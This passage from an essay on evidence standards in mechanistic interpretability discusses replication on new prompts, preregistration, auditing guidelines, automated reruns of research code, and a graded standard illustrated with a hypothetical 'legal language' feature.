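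The team can write its own variations on the four transcripts. This often helps, but the variations share most of their content with the originals, and those that still trigger the behaviour may do so for a different reason. The team would do better to use all four transcripts, describe the feature as a lead, and state in advance what it expects the feature to do in the next case. If the lead suggests an easy precaution, waiting for a proper replication could be the wrong decision.

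### Exploratory work

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes strict statistical standards but exempts exploratory work, because such work is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them. It also exempts studies of how usable people find an explanation, which aren't about the model's inner workings.

The exemption for exploratory work is sensible. A researcher exploring a new model may look at 50 candidate features in an afternoon, and writing new templates for each would mostly waste time on features that lead nowhere. Early searches also tend to be small, so a strict test would throw out many real effects along with the false ones.

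The objection is that exploratory results are rarely treated as exploratory for long. A researcher might write "Feature 4,012 may respond to legal language" in the body of a paper but leave out "may" in the abstract, and a later paper might then cite the claim as established. The exemption should therefore apply to individual claims, not whole papers. *Dead Salmons* recommends that papers report whether each claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open. A researcher who does this can publish an exploratory result without overstating it.

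### Preregistration

Researchers have proposed several standards that could replace or supplement a second prompt set. One is preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before running the test. Psychologists adopted it after many of their published findings failed to replicate, and *Dead Salmons* lists it among the practices that would help interpretability accumulate knowledge.

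*Null Controls* fixed its main measure and its rules for selecting and matching features in a plan dated 1 September 2026. The plan also required the study to withdraw its claim if the confidence interval for the difference between selected and control features included zero. The first run supported 46% of the selected features and 7% of the controls. The study then made seven changes, including redefining a feature's label, using a gentler form of ablation, comparing each feature with three controls instead of one, and dropping features that were too rare to test. The final figures were 45% for selected features and 0.5% for controls.

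The plan didn't prevent these changes, but readers can judge them because both the plan and the changes are on record. The large gap was there from the start, so the changes don't undermine the main claim. The very low rate for controls is due more to later decisions, and it would have been 2% with only one control per feature.

Preregistration is also easier to evade in interpretability than in medicine. Doctors register a trial before the patients' results exist, but anyone can run a public language model on the test prompts before registering a prediction. A timestamp is therefore weaker evidence that the prediction came before the results, unless someone else writes the test prompts afterwards or keeps them private, as in the MIB benchmark.

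### Shared guidelines for auditing

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field needs common guidelines for checking its experiments. It begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

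Their sample guidelines include testing explanations on held-out kinds of text, reporting results on random or complete sets of examples, running the method on null baselines, and following up correlations with interventions. Replication on new prompts is one item on this list, with no special status. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop the guidelines on a public platform, where anyone could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of a paper at any time. They also suggest software that tracks which claims depend on which others and warns everyone relying on an assumption when it turns out to be false.

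They answer the objection that standards would stifle creative research by saying that the guidelines should cover only the minimum and that the community should drop any it can't justify. They call the guidelines "guides, not doctrines" and base them partly on GRADE, a system that doctors and statisticians use to rate the certainty of medical evidence.

The platform is still a proposal, and it would depend on people doing careful checking that, as Lan and colleagues admit, earns them little prestige. But it would fill a gap, because a requirement at publication doesn't address replications that fail later. Such results now are likely to end up in a chat server or a forum comment, where few readers of the original paper will see them.

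### Rerunning the code

A more basic check is whether a study's code produces the reported results. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a study's plan, code and report, reruns the experiments and fills in a checklist. The researchers tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents produced 20 of these, including ten attempts to replicate known results, and the other ten were code repositories from published human work.

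More than 90% of the studies had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80% had at least one in coherence, meaning the fit between plan, results and conclusions. These rates overstate the problems. The reproducibility checks cover code quality as well as results, so a repeated block of code counts as a failure, and on that item the agent agreed with human experts only 30% to 40% of the time. A study also failed an item if any one of three runs of the agent failed it. A less excusable failure was that all 20 AI-written studies and four of the ten human ones lacked adequate error bars or significance tests for their main results.

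Some of the problems were serious. One AI-written study of how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the full model's. The agent got 0.72 and traced the difference to the study's code, which used only the first 20 examples, a limit the study didn't disclose. Another study concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit for IOI, even though the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Human experts working from the same checklist found 87 failures. The agent caught 67 of those, plus 51 that the experts had missed.

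Rerunning code on the original prompts can't show whether a finding depends on those prompts. The checklist includes an item for new data, but a finding passes if it holds on at least one new example, and the agent may make up to three attempts to find suitable data. If the attempts are independent, a claim true of only half of all prompts would pass 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³), and one true of a fifth would pass 49%. Bai and colleagues warn that a pass doesn't guarantee that results carry over to other settings.

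Automated research may make the problem of selection worse. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes and tests explanations of how models work. One of the agents retests supported conclusions with other methods, datasets or models, which is more than many human papers do. But if a conclusion fails, the system revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tries again until the result holds up or the budget runs out. Unless each round uses data the system hasn't seen, the retests help select the conclusion and are no longer an independent check on it.

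### Causal tests and practical use

A causal claim needs both an intervention and fresh prompts to run it on. Many researchers would put a causal test ahead of a second prompt set, and the "keys" feature is a good argument for that order, since one ablation did more to test the explanation than five prompt sets. But an ablation result also depends on the prompts used, and it is subject to selection bias if the researcher chose the feature for its ablation effect on those same prompts. Different causal tests can also give conflicting results. In *Null Controls*, activating a feature supported 100 of the 222 labels that ablation had not supported, and failed to support 21 of the 183 that ablation had supported.

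Others judge a finding by its usefulness. On this view, if amplifying a feature makes a model more honest, it doesn't matter whether the feature "really" represents honesty. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define success and measure it on realistic examples. *Dead Salmons* expresses sympathy for the practical view but points out that a test of usefulness without a null or a measure of uncertainty can also produce false discoveries.

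In a steering experiment, Ma and colleagues strongly amplified each of the top three "reasoning" features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% or 13.6%, depending on the feature. Steering a model strongly in almost any direction can damage its answers, so even the two large drops are weak evidence about whether the features represent reasoning.

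Usefulness is a good standard when the claim is practical. A company that wants to predict when GPT-2 will fail could use the "keys" feature without knowing what causes the errors. But it would need to know how well the feature works on its own customers' prompts, so it would have to replicate the finding on them. If those prompts never mention keys, the feature is useless to the company, however well it worked on the original 300 prompts.

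### A graded standard for one feature

The evidence required should depend on the claim. Replication on disjoint prompts should be compulsory for recurrence claims, because they are about prompts that nobody has run. It should be optional for most other claims. A single threshold for every finding, like the overlap of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for circuits, would be too strict for a preliminary finding and too lax for a finding about a system that a hospital relies on.

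| Claim about feature 4,012 | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It separated these legal and non-legal prompts best | The prompts, the code and the size of the search |
| It responds to legal prompts made from these templates | New prompts from the same templates, or a permutation test that covers the whole search |
| It responds to legal language | Several sets with new templates and kinds of text, plus tests of rival explanations such as surface words |
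| The model uses it to predict legal language | All of the above, plus ablation on new prompts, with matched features for comparison |
| It is the model's representation of law | All of the above, plus evidence that no other feature or combination of features does the job as well |
| A company can rely on it to detect legal requests | Error rates on the company's own traffic, including requests that users disguise |

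The legal feature from the earlier examples ranked first out of 16,000. That ranking is enough for the claim in the table's top row, and the researcher can publish it as a lead immediately.

The researcher tests the feature on the eight new prompt sets from the earlier example, where the average difference in activation between legal and non-legal prompts is 0.34. The feature clearly recurs, though not in every set. Many papers would report a feature for legal language at this point.

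But suppose the researcher then inserts "hereby" and "pursuant to" into recipes, and the feature's activation rises by 0.30. When they rewrite contracts in plain English, the difference from non-legal text falls to 0.04. All eight prompt sets used formal legal phrasing, so they shared the same confound. "Formal legal phrasing" is the better description, but it needs its own test. If it is correct, the feature should be active on a mock contract between two children about sharing a bicycle, and inactive on a lawyer's plain-language email about a real lawsuit.

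If both predictions hold, the researcher can then test whether the model uses the feature. Suppose that ablating feature 4,012 lowers the probability of the correct next word by 6 percentage points on new formal legal text and changes almost nothing on other text. Suppose also that ablating other features that are equally active on the legal text lowers that probability by only 0.5 points. These results would support the claim that the model uses feature 4,012 to predict formal legal phrasing. If ablating it had no effect, the feature could still be a good detector of such phrasing, and the researcher would make only that weaker claim.

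The claim that this feature is the model's representation of law probably can't be established. The evidence suggests that the feature responds to phrasing, and an SAE trained from another seed may have no matching feature. A comparison with random-weight models would rule out another explanation but wouldn't show that the feature is unique. The practical claim doesn't depend on what the feature represents. A company could test the feature directly on its own traffic, but the feature would probably miss most requests for legal advice, because people rarely write "hereby" when they ask about a dispute with their landlord. If the company wanted to cite the feature in a regulatory filing, the filability rule would also require it to show that other defensible analyses lead to the same statement.

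Researchers could game a graded standard by making a modest claim in the methods section and a bold one in the title. Reviewers should apply the standard to the boldest version of the claim in the paper, which is usually the one others repeat. In this example, a title about "a feature for legal language" would fail, even though the feature replicated on new templates.
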